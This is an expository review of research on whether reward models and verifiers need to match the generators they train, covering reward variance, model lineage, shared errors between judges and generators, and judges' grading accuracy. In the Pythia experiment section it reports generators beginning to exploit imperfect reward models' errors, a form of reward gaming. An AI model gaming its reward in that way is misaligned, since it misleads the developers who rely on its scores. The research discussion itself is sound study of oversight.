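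The likely reason is the training data. The generators learned from 12.3 million problems with Python solutions that GPT-3.5 had written, and after this training even the smallest generator was only five points behind the largest, so using a bigger one could improve results only a little. In the 2021 experiments, the larger generators were much better than the smaller ones. The two results are compatible because in both cases parameters helped most in the role where size still made a large difference.

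The results for the 1.3B generator are the most useful for assessing the parity claim. Smaller verifiers improved its score, but less than one of equal size did. A verifier a tenth of the generator's size added 3.5 points, about a quarter of the 13.3 that the equal-sized verifier added, and the 350M verifier added about three quarters as much as the equal-sized one. The pattern was less regular on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems with varied wording. With the 1.3B generator, the three verifiers reached 72.2%, 72.3% and 75.6%, but the best result, 79.0%, came from the 350M generator with the 1.3B verifier. Some of the verifiers' intermediate scores also made little sense even when the final verdict was right, so Liu and colleagues suspected, as Cobbe and colleagues had, that the verifiers partly relied on superficial patterns.

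### Proofs at the frontier

In both of those experiments, a program could label a solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. A proof usually has no such answer, so someone has to judge the reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote solutions in steps. Filtering left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

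Human annotators, most with advanced graduate training in mathematics, graded every step with the official solution available for reference. Three rounds of review followed, and the process took more than 500 hours in total. A step failed if it was wrong, used a result without adequate justification, or depended on an earlier mistake. Overall, 58% of the steps passed, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no faulty step.

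Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model wrote correctly (its solve rate) with the share it judged the same way the annotators did (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

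This comparison overstates the verifier's ability, though. A model that marked every step as correct without reading it would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate, and catching a single error would push it higher. Weaker verifiers come close to this behaviour. The averages published for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the faulty ones. It would agree with the annotators on roughly 61% of all steps, slightly above the 58% it would get by approving everything, but it would be nearly useless for training. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44% of the faulty steps and GPT-5, the best verifier, about 79%.

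Some of the missed errors show why long proofs differ from puzzles. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model that did fairly well on the benchmark, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. To catch such an error, a verifier has to notice what is missing from the argument, which probably takes understanding closer to what writing a proof requires.

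A more basic limit is that when a model checks its own work, the checker and the generator are the same model. Even if it checks much better than it writes, this doesn't show that a weaker model could do the checking. *Hard2Verify* also has some evidence on whether a weaker model could. gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, caught about 57% of the faulty steps, more than Claude Sonnet 4, which had written over a third of the solutions. However, the models that were better at solving hard problems were roughly the ones that ranked higher as verifiers.

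In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied both self-checking and checking by another model. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a generator's average accuracy after a verifier has filtered or reweighted its responses. Some of the weakest models, including Llama 2 7B and two models with half a billion parameters, gained nothing from checking their own answers to mathematics problems under nearly every method, although they could solve some of the problems. For these models, a verifier as capable as the generator was usually not enough to improve accuracy. Models trained with more compute achieved a larger share of the improvement still available to them, at least with certain methods.

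When the generator and verifier were different models, the gain rose with the verifier's capability and fell with the generator's. A weak verifier paired with a strong generator is therefore the least promising combination, but opponents of the parity claim need it to work. A strong verifier may do little better with a strong generator, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak and strong verifiers both miss more of a strong generator's errors. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" in a nearly opposite sense, for cases where a model writes a correct response and the verifier fails to pick it out.

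More recent models often gain little from checking themselves, but for a different reason: they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that self-checking brought the smallest gains, and that better problem-solvers did not gain more from it. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek families of reasoning models already used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively. Across tasks, checking helped most in mathematics and logic, as one would expect from the argument from short checks.

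### Writing without understanding

The main objection to the whole argument is that language models may write better than they understand. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose that training a model to reproduce expert text gives it an ability to write that doesn't depend on understanding what it writes. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

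Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, asking each model to write a response and to pick the correct response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat humans at writing but did worse than them at picking. The gap grew when the wrong candidates contained subtle errors. When choosing the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% against obviously wrong alternatives and 19% against carefully misleading ones, while humans stayed accurate throughout. The models also made frequent mistakes on simple questions about passages they had just written.

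The hypothesis holds that a person who writes as well as a given model would understand considerably more than the model does. This could be true even of a model that checks better than it writes, though people sometimes take the hypothesis to mean that models check worse than they write. The scores for the two tasks are also not directly comparable. A written response passed if human raters found it acceptable, so many different responses could pass, whereas the picking task had one right answer among candidates that were sometimes designed to mislead. Unlike a reward model, the models had also received no training as judges.

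The objection does undermine the use of writing ability as a measure of understanding, and the parity claim relies on that measure when it refers to the capacity needed to write a text. If a model can write a passage it doesn't understand, a reward model built from a copy of it may not understand the passage either. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong, and another in which it graded an answer correctly although it could not answer the question itself.

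The best later evidence on facts suggests that checking is easier, with some exceptions. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. The models could generally recognize a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 was also better at recognizing real facts than stating them. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but when shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

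Song and colleagues found that most models gained nothing from checking their own answers in information retrieval. The basketball test may have come out differently because the researchers supplied the wrong answers. A model's own wrong answers come from the same faulty memory that it then uses to check them, so it is more likely to accept them. A reward model built from the generator's checkpoint could have this weakness too.

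The exceptions in *The Future of Facts* would matter in training. After learning that a fact had changed, the open models stated only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A reward model like this would do little to stop a generator from giving outdated answers. Among the commercial models, the smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones. Losing the ability to reject false statements is worse for a small reward model, because a generator can then score well with made-up facts.

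## The case that fit between the two models matters more than understanding

Training relies on differences between the scores of the responses the generator writes, so a reward model that ranks those responses perfectly can still hardly improve the generator if their scores are nearly equal. Developers may therefore need to worry less about a reward model's general understanding and more about how it scores the output of the particular generator they are training.

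### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Suppose a generator writes one of three responses to a prompt, each with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, from worst to best, so it ranks them perfectly. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1 in the same order. It swaps the two worst responses, so it ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

In the simplest policy gradient method (the family that includes PPO), the first update pushes each response's probability up or down in proportion to

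$$p\,(r - \bar{r})$$

where $p$ is the response's current probability, $r$ is its score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the generator's responses.

| Scores, worst to best | Average score | Push toward the best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1, 0, 1 | 0.367 | 0.211 |

The less accurate reward model pushes the generator toward the best response about 63 times as hard as the more accurate one does. Its mistake about the two worst responses does little harm, because both score below average and so become less likely.

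The relevant property is reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the generator's average score on that prompt. It is about 0.00007 for the first reward model and 0.20 for the second. Reward variance depends on both the generator and the reward model, because it averages over the responses that a particular generator tends to write.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes training slow. The time a generator needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

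$$\text{(reward variance)}^{-1/3}$$

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. It was already known that low variance makes the first update small, but later updates might have grown quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the rate at which the updates can grow is also small. The theorem only sets a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, or progress in the right direction.

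A further theorem shows that, for any starting generator, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single very good response and scores near zero to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. The proof relies on a simplified generator that stores a separate adjustable number for every complete response, instead of sharing weights across all responses as real language models do. What this generator learns about one response therefore does not carry over to others.

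Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem, because it selects the highest-scoring response however narrow the margin, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. In the example, best-of-N with the narrow-scoring reward model would never select a worse response over a better one. With the other reward model, it would select the worst response whenever the sample contained both bad responses but not the good one.

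Flat scores, such as 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, can also be easy to fix. Multiplying them by 100 keeps the ranking and makes every push on the generator 100 times as large, much as a higher learning rate would. Rescaling helps less if the scores are flat on some prompts and spread out on others, because a factor large enough for the flat prompts would be far too large for the rest.

### Testing the theory

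To test the theory fairly, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale. They divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 sampled responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. Reward variance is then roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest arises because some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, and it doesn't push the generator toward one response over another.

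The main generator was Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on demonstrations. The gold evaluator, which stood in for true quality, was a public reward model called ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on its preferences, each starting from the generator's checkpoint. They varied the share of training prompts whose response pairs came from the generator, and the other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but flat reward model by shrinking the gold evaluator's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts.

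| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The generator was trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The flattened gold evaluator improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Even the ordinary gold evaluator, which was also used to measure quality, improved it more slowly at first than one of the trained reward models did. With longer training, the imperfect reward models lost this advantage as the generator began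 to exploit their errors, and quality stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell.

This is good evidence that understanding isn't enough. The flattened reward model distinguished better responses from worse without error, yet a scorer that was right on 66% of the generator's pairs was more useful within the same training budget. However, the flattening was artificial, and it's unclear how often an accurate reward model is this flat in practice.

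The evidence that reward variance predicts the outcome is weaker. Across six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on either kind of response correlated negatively with it. Three further experiments with Pythia-1B as the generator changed the fine-tuning data or the gold evaluator, and the correlation for variance was only between 0.26 and 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation in all four experiments, at 0.94 in the first and between 0.29 and 0.89 in the others. A reward model apparently needs both properties, but six data points per experiment are too few to determine how much of each.

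Reward variance also depends partly on understanding. A reward model that lacks a fact gives nearly the same score to responses that differ only on that fact, so missing knowledge lowers its variance too. The theory shows that a well-informed reward model can still have low variance, but it doesn't show that a model can produce useful differences in score without the relevant knowledge.

### Different generators, different best reward models

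Because reward variance depends on the generator, no single reward model is best for every generator. Suppose a geometry problem has two excellent solutions, one using coordinates and one using a clever construction. One reward model gives a high score only to the coordinate solution, and another only to the construction. A generator that almost never finds the construction will get the same low score from the second reward model nearly every time and learn very little. A different generator, equally good on average but inclined toward constructions, will learn quickly from the second reward model and slowly from the first. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for the same simplified generator as before.

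They then trained six generators of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true quality for the three smallest generators under two algorithms. RLOO uses the raw differences between scores. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

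| Generator and algorithm | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.176 | 0.108 | 0.148 | 0.173 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.280 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.290 | 0.279 | 0.281 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.139 |

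With RLOO, each of the three generators improved most with a different reward model. The 8B reward model, the largest of the four, was the best for only one of them. The three larger generators all did best with the 3B reward model, though for one of these the differences were within the noise. This is some evidence against a rule that bigger reward models are better, but the reward models also differed in family and training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate size.

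RM-Gemma-2B shows that relying on variance alone is risky. For all six generators, it had the highest reward variance, and training with it produced the largest rise in the training score. But it was the least accurate on the generators' responses, and it gave the smallest gain in true quality for four of them.

### Whether the effect survives GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should remove much of the problem with flat scores. If a group contains each of the three responses from the earlier example once, the standard deviation is 0.0082 for the narrow scores and 0.45 for the wide ones. After the division, the push toward the best response is 0.408 with the narrow scores and 0.469 with the wide ones, so the ratio between the two pushes falls from 63 to 1.15.

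The effect is even stronger with only two responses per prompt, which Razin and colleagues seem to have used. The division always leaves the two scores at a fixed distance from their average, whether they originally differed by 0.01 or by 10, so only their ranking matters.

The best reward model still varied between generators in the GRPO runs. Pythia-1B did clearly best with GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest reward variance of the four for that generator. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did slightly better with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, while the differences for Llama-3.2-1B were no larger than the noise. Fit seems to matter under GRPO too, but probably because of how a reward model ranks responses, not how far apart it scores them. No run combined GRPO with the flattened gold evaluator, which would have been the most direct test.

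Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies errors as much as real differences. Suppose the reward model with the narrow scores makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best response then outscores the worst only about 76% of the time. When the order is wrong, RLOO makes a small update in the wrong direction, but GRPO makes a full-sized one. Training with a reward model that can barely distinguish the responses may therefore be slow under RLOO and unreliable under GRPO.

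### Reward models from a different lineage

A larger set of experiments suggests that a model's lineage, the chain of checkpoints it descends from, also affects fit. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests static accuracy with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them.

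Malik and colleagues first tested whether the benchmark predicts success in best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked a response. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87, and factuality was the most predictive of the benchmark's six areas. They had also tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much, so the high correlation comes from a generator weak enough to make plenty of errors.

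PPO gave a different picture. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tasks, taking the best checkpoint from each set of runs. The generator's average before training was 54.1. These rows are representative:

| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
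| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models shared the generator's lineage and had trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but this made almost no difference to the PPO results, which all fell between 59.5 and 60.7. Only reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately degraded with reversed labels did worse, and the generator trained with the worst of these scored 38.0.

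Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among 16 responses. But in PPO, the highest-scoring one raised the generator's average by only 0.4 points. A reward model trained on partly reversed labels did better, despite a benchmark score more than 30 points lower. Changing only the preference data also hurt, though less. Reward models that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT but were trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, led to PPO results of 57.0 and 58.5.

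The evidence on lineage is narrow. It comes from one generator and three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the generator, because PPO is harder to implement when the tokenizers differ. This excluded reward models from other families, such as Alibaba's Qwen. Razin and colleagues' Pythia generators improved with every reward model built from Gemma or Llama, which are different families from Pythia, so a shared lineage isn't necessary for progress. The comparison included no Pythia-based reward model, so it doesn't show how much more a shared lineage would have helped.

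### Shared knowledge or familiar text

Meta's reasoning about Llama 2 would suggest that shared knowledge explains the lineage effect. If it did, the PPO results would support the parity claim, at least in the sense that the reward model must know what the generator knows.

This is unlikely, because Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They are the same size, presumably share most of their knowledge of the world, and differ only in their training after that point. If anything, the Instruct model seems to be the more capable starting point, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from it scored higher on the benchmark. The generator still learned less from those reward models, even though they apparently understood more.

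A rival explanation is that a reward model works best on familiar text. The strongest evidence comes from the five reward models in the Pythia experiment, which started from one checkpoint and therefore had the same size and initial knowledge. When pairs from the generator replaced all the dataset's pairs, accuracy on the generator's responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0% and the reward variance doubled, while accuracy on the dataset's responses fell.

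*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) tested the same idea during training, using GPT-2-medium (345 million parameters) as both the generator and the reward model. In each of two rounds, the researchers selected the 2,000 preference pairs closest in style to the generator's current writing, updated the reward model on them and continued PPO. After the second round, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the four versions of the method won 53% to 59% of comparisons against ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on 2,000 pairs. Two of the four also won 55% against PPO with a reward model trained on 75,000 pairs. The models were tiny by current standards, no humans judged the results, and some of these margins may be chance, but the experiment varied how familiar the training text was while keeping both models the same size.

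Familiarity with the generator's text also explains why the Skywork data did worse in PPO. The Tulu data include responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, so training on them exposed reward models to the generator's style. A reward model that started from the generator's checkpoint and was trained on the Skywork data had the generator's knowledge but less exposure to its text.

But it can't be the whole explanation. One reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had trained only on the Tulu data, and PPO with it still reached only 56.4. Yet this reward model chose better among 16 of the generator's responses than any reward model with the generator's lineage. It could evidently judge the text the generator wrote at the start of PPO, so the problem must have been something that best-of-16 doesn't test. Its scores may have varied too little for the generator to learn quickly, or the generator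 may have moved during training towards text that the reward model overrated. Measuring the variance of its rewards on the generator's responses would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Some of the lineage effect could also come from PPO's value function rather than from the reward model's scores. If Malik and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, then replacing the reward model also changed the value function's starting point. The resulting value function could have been poor at predicting this generator's scores.

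### The cost of similarity

A reward model that resembles the generator may also share its faults. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model or its lineage higher than other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated reward models by training data. In PPO, such a preference might help by giving the generator a steady signal, or it might reward habits that only the two models share.

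Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the problem for judges. They measured how similar two models are by how often they make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

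Suppose a generator and a judge each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 68% of the questions. If the actual figure is 84%, it exceeds 68% by 16 points out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

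This much similarity greatly reduces how many errors the judge can catch. With independent errors, both models are wrong on 4% of the questions, so the judge correctly answers 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong. With a similarity of 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and that share falls to 40%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, and static accuracy on other models' responses might not reveal the difference.

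Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour similar models by having nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across the models, a judge's marks correlated with its similarity to the model it was marking at an average of 0.84.

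Much of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked, all nine correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant. Similarity had a larger effect on the marks of smaller judges. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. It also didn't use the judges' marks to train a generator.

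In the same paper, Goel and colleagues ran an experiment that did involve training, though with labels instead of scores. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 15 language tasks, then trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the smaller models' answers. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' errors had initially differed more. This relationship held, though more weakly, after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. The smaller model got some questions right that the larger one missed even after fine-tuning on correct answers. When trained on the smaller model's answers, the larger model got 42% of these questions right, so some of what it learned was knowledge that the smaller model had and it lacked.

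These results count against the advice to match lineages. A reward model from the generator's own lineage may give clearer training signals on familiar text, but a less similar one is more likely to catch the generator's mistakes and to contain information the generator lacks. The better choice probably depends on the task, because shared errors do less harm when the reward model mainly scores style than when it has to check facts.

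Finding a capable reward model with different weaknesses may also be getting harder. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A strong reward model from another company may therefore share more of the generator's weaknesses than a developer would expect.

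## Whether a judge must be able to do the task it grades

A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell whether another model's answer is right. If so, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the generator will miss many of the generator's errors. Researchers can test whether judges have this limitation without training a generator. They have judges grade a fixed set of responses, then compare each judge's grading accuracy with its own ability to do the task.

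### Size, data and accuracy

The first measurements came from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained seven reward models for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. Each doubling of the model's size raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.8 percentage points, and each doubling of the data raised it by about 1.1. Within this range, a developer who halved the size of the reward model would need roughly three times as many comparisons to keep the same accuracy. With all the data, the 6.7B model came close to the accuracy of a single human labeler.

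Two of their other tests come close to measuring reading comprehension. In one, the reward model had to choose between a summary and a copy with the participants' roles reversed, so that, for example, the roommate owes the writer money. The 1.3B model chose the reversed copy 7.1% of the time and the 6.7B model 2.8%. In the other, labelers improved summaries with the smallest edits they could. The 1.3B model preferred the edited version 79.4% of the time, the 6.7B model 82.8%, and a separate group of people 84.1%. The larger model did better on both tests, but the smaller one understood the text well enough to judge most of the pairs correctly. Some of the remaining mistakes had little to do with comprehension. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7B model preferred the new version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

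Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a similar pattern for dialogue over a wider range of sizes. From 13 million to 52 billion parameters, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model or its training data grew by a given factor. The trend was less regular on some datasets, including the Reddit summaries. Accuracy also fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three possible reasons: telling good responses apart may take more ability, the training data contained few of them, and two good responses are likely to have similar scores. Only the first reason concerns understanding, and the experiment can't separate it from the other two.

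*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most datasets and tasks, training a reward model on more of the data did not improve its accuracy. On RewardBench, more data sometimes lowered accuracy.

The effect of size is more consistent, but it doesn't show which of a larger model's advantages matters. Researchers have tested whether a judge needs to be able to do the task by comparing its grading on questions it can and can't answer.

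### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three models (Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) answered questions from 21 tasks. Eleven judges, most of them stronger than those three, then marked each answer as correct or incorrect without seeing the correct answer. The judges also answered the questions themselves. The table gives five judges' grading scores, out of 100, on questions they answered correctly and on questions they got wrong. GSM8K is grade-school mathematics, MMLU-Pro is college-level multiple choice, and the writing questions come from a set with human preferences.

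| Judge | GSM8K: right / wrong | MMLU-Pro: right / wrong | Writing: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97 / 0 | 89 / 33 | 94 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98 / 0 | 91 / 35 | 91 / 28 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 97 / 91 | 89 / 35 | 92 / 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98 / 71 | 89 / 44 | 89 / 38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 / 47 | 86 / 55 | 85 / 50 |

Across all 11 judges, the gap was between 32 and 56 points on MMLU-Pro and between 35 and 84 on writing. On GSM8K it ranged from 6 to 98, but the stronger judges got so few of these questions wrong that their second score means little.

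At first sight, judges seem to need the answer before they can grade one. But most of the gap could be an effect of the scoring. The score is F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts everything. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, its F1 is

$$\frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

Questions that the judge gets wrong tend to be hard for the other models too. If those models are right 80% of the time on questions the judge can answer and 20% of the time on the rest, a judge that accepts every answer scores 89 on the first group and 33 on the second. Llama 3.1 405B had the same scores on MMLU-Pro. It didn't accept every answer, but a gap of this size doesn't prove that knowing the answer helped it grade. The same effect probably explains why Gemma 3 4B, the smallest judge, had the smallest gap on MMLU-Pro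 and writing. It fails many questions that are easy enough for the other models, so more of the answers it grades on those questions are right.

Lin and colleagues scored the judges separately on right and wrong answers. The judges did much better on right answers, largely because they were too lenient. On average, the share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Even on MMLU-Pro questions they had solved themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers.

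The researchers then measured how much of the link between answering and judging remains once the correctness of the marked answer is held fixed. For each question, let $G$ record whether the judge answers it correctly, $J$ whether the judge marks the other model's answer correctly, and $A$ whether that answer is right. With $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

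$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

They calculated it for every judge on each of the three datasets in the table. It was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and between 0.3 and 0.5 in the other eight. They conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation this low can still matter a good deal. Suppose a judge can answer 70% of the questions behind a set of wrong answers, and correctly marks 75% of those answers as wrong. A correlation of 0.25 then means that it marks 82% of them as wrong when it can answer the question and 58% when it can't. However, the correlation doesn't control for the difficulty of the question. Some questions are confusing both to answer and to mark, which would produce a correlation even if the judge didn't use its own answer.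 Differences in general strength between judges can't be the cause, since each correlation covers a single judge.

A judge can sometimes grade work that it couldn't have produced. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but wrote a fully correct proof for fewer than 60% of them. It also served as the judge, and its verdicts on a sample of 240 proofs agreed closely with those of human graders. Where they disagreed, Gemini was usually too strict, for instance rejecting a proof that correctly used an unfamiliar theorem. But no other developer's model solved more than 37% of the problems, so this judge was much stronger than most of the generators it graded. The result supports the view that judging is easier than writing, but doesn't show that a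 judge weaker than the generator would be good enough.

### Harder problems and stronger generators

*Variation in Verification* examines pairings of weak and strong models in more detail. It used GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, and 14 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning about written passages and science. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and the study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models. The verifiers, who were not given the known answer, then graded eight of each generator's solutions to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

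The study separately measures how often a verifier accepts correct solutions and how often it rejects incorrect ones, and finds that the two rates depend on different factors.

Problem difficulty mainly affects whether verifiers accept correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong solutions. Verifiers seem to reject more correct solutions to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own solutions are more often wrong on hard problems, so they reject correct ones that disagree. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier's reasoning contained a mistake of this kind.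 This is direct evidence that judging can depend on the ability to do the task, at least for models that judge by solving.

The strength of the generator, by contrast, mainly affects whether verifiers reject wrong solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The same general trend held for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. Gupta and Joshi cite the two figures to show that the rejection rate falls as the generator gets stronger. The figures compare two different generators, not one generator at two points in its training, so they don't show how quickly a verifier would fall behind during reinforcement learning.

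Suppose a generator solves 60% of the problems and the verifier accepts every right solution. If the verifier also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 82% of the solutions it accepts are right, compared with 64% if it rejects only 17%. The second figure is barely above the 60% expected without a verifier. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so matching the generator's parameter count is not enough to catch its errors.

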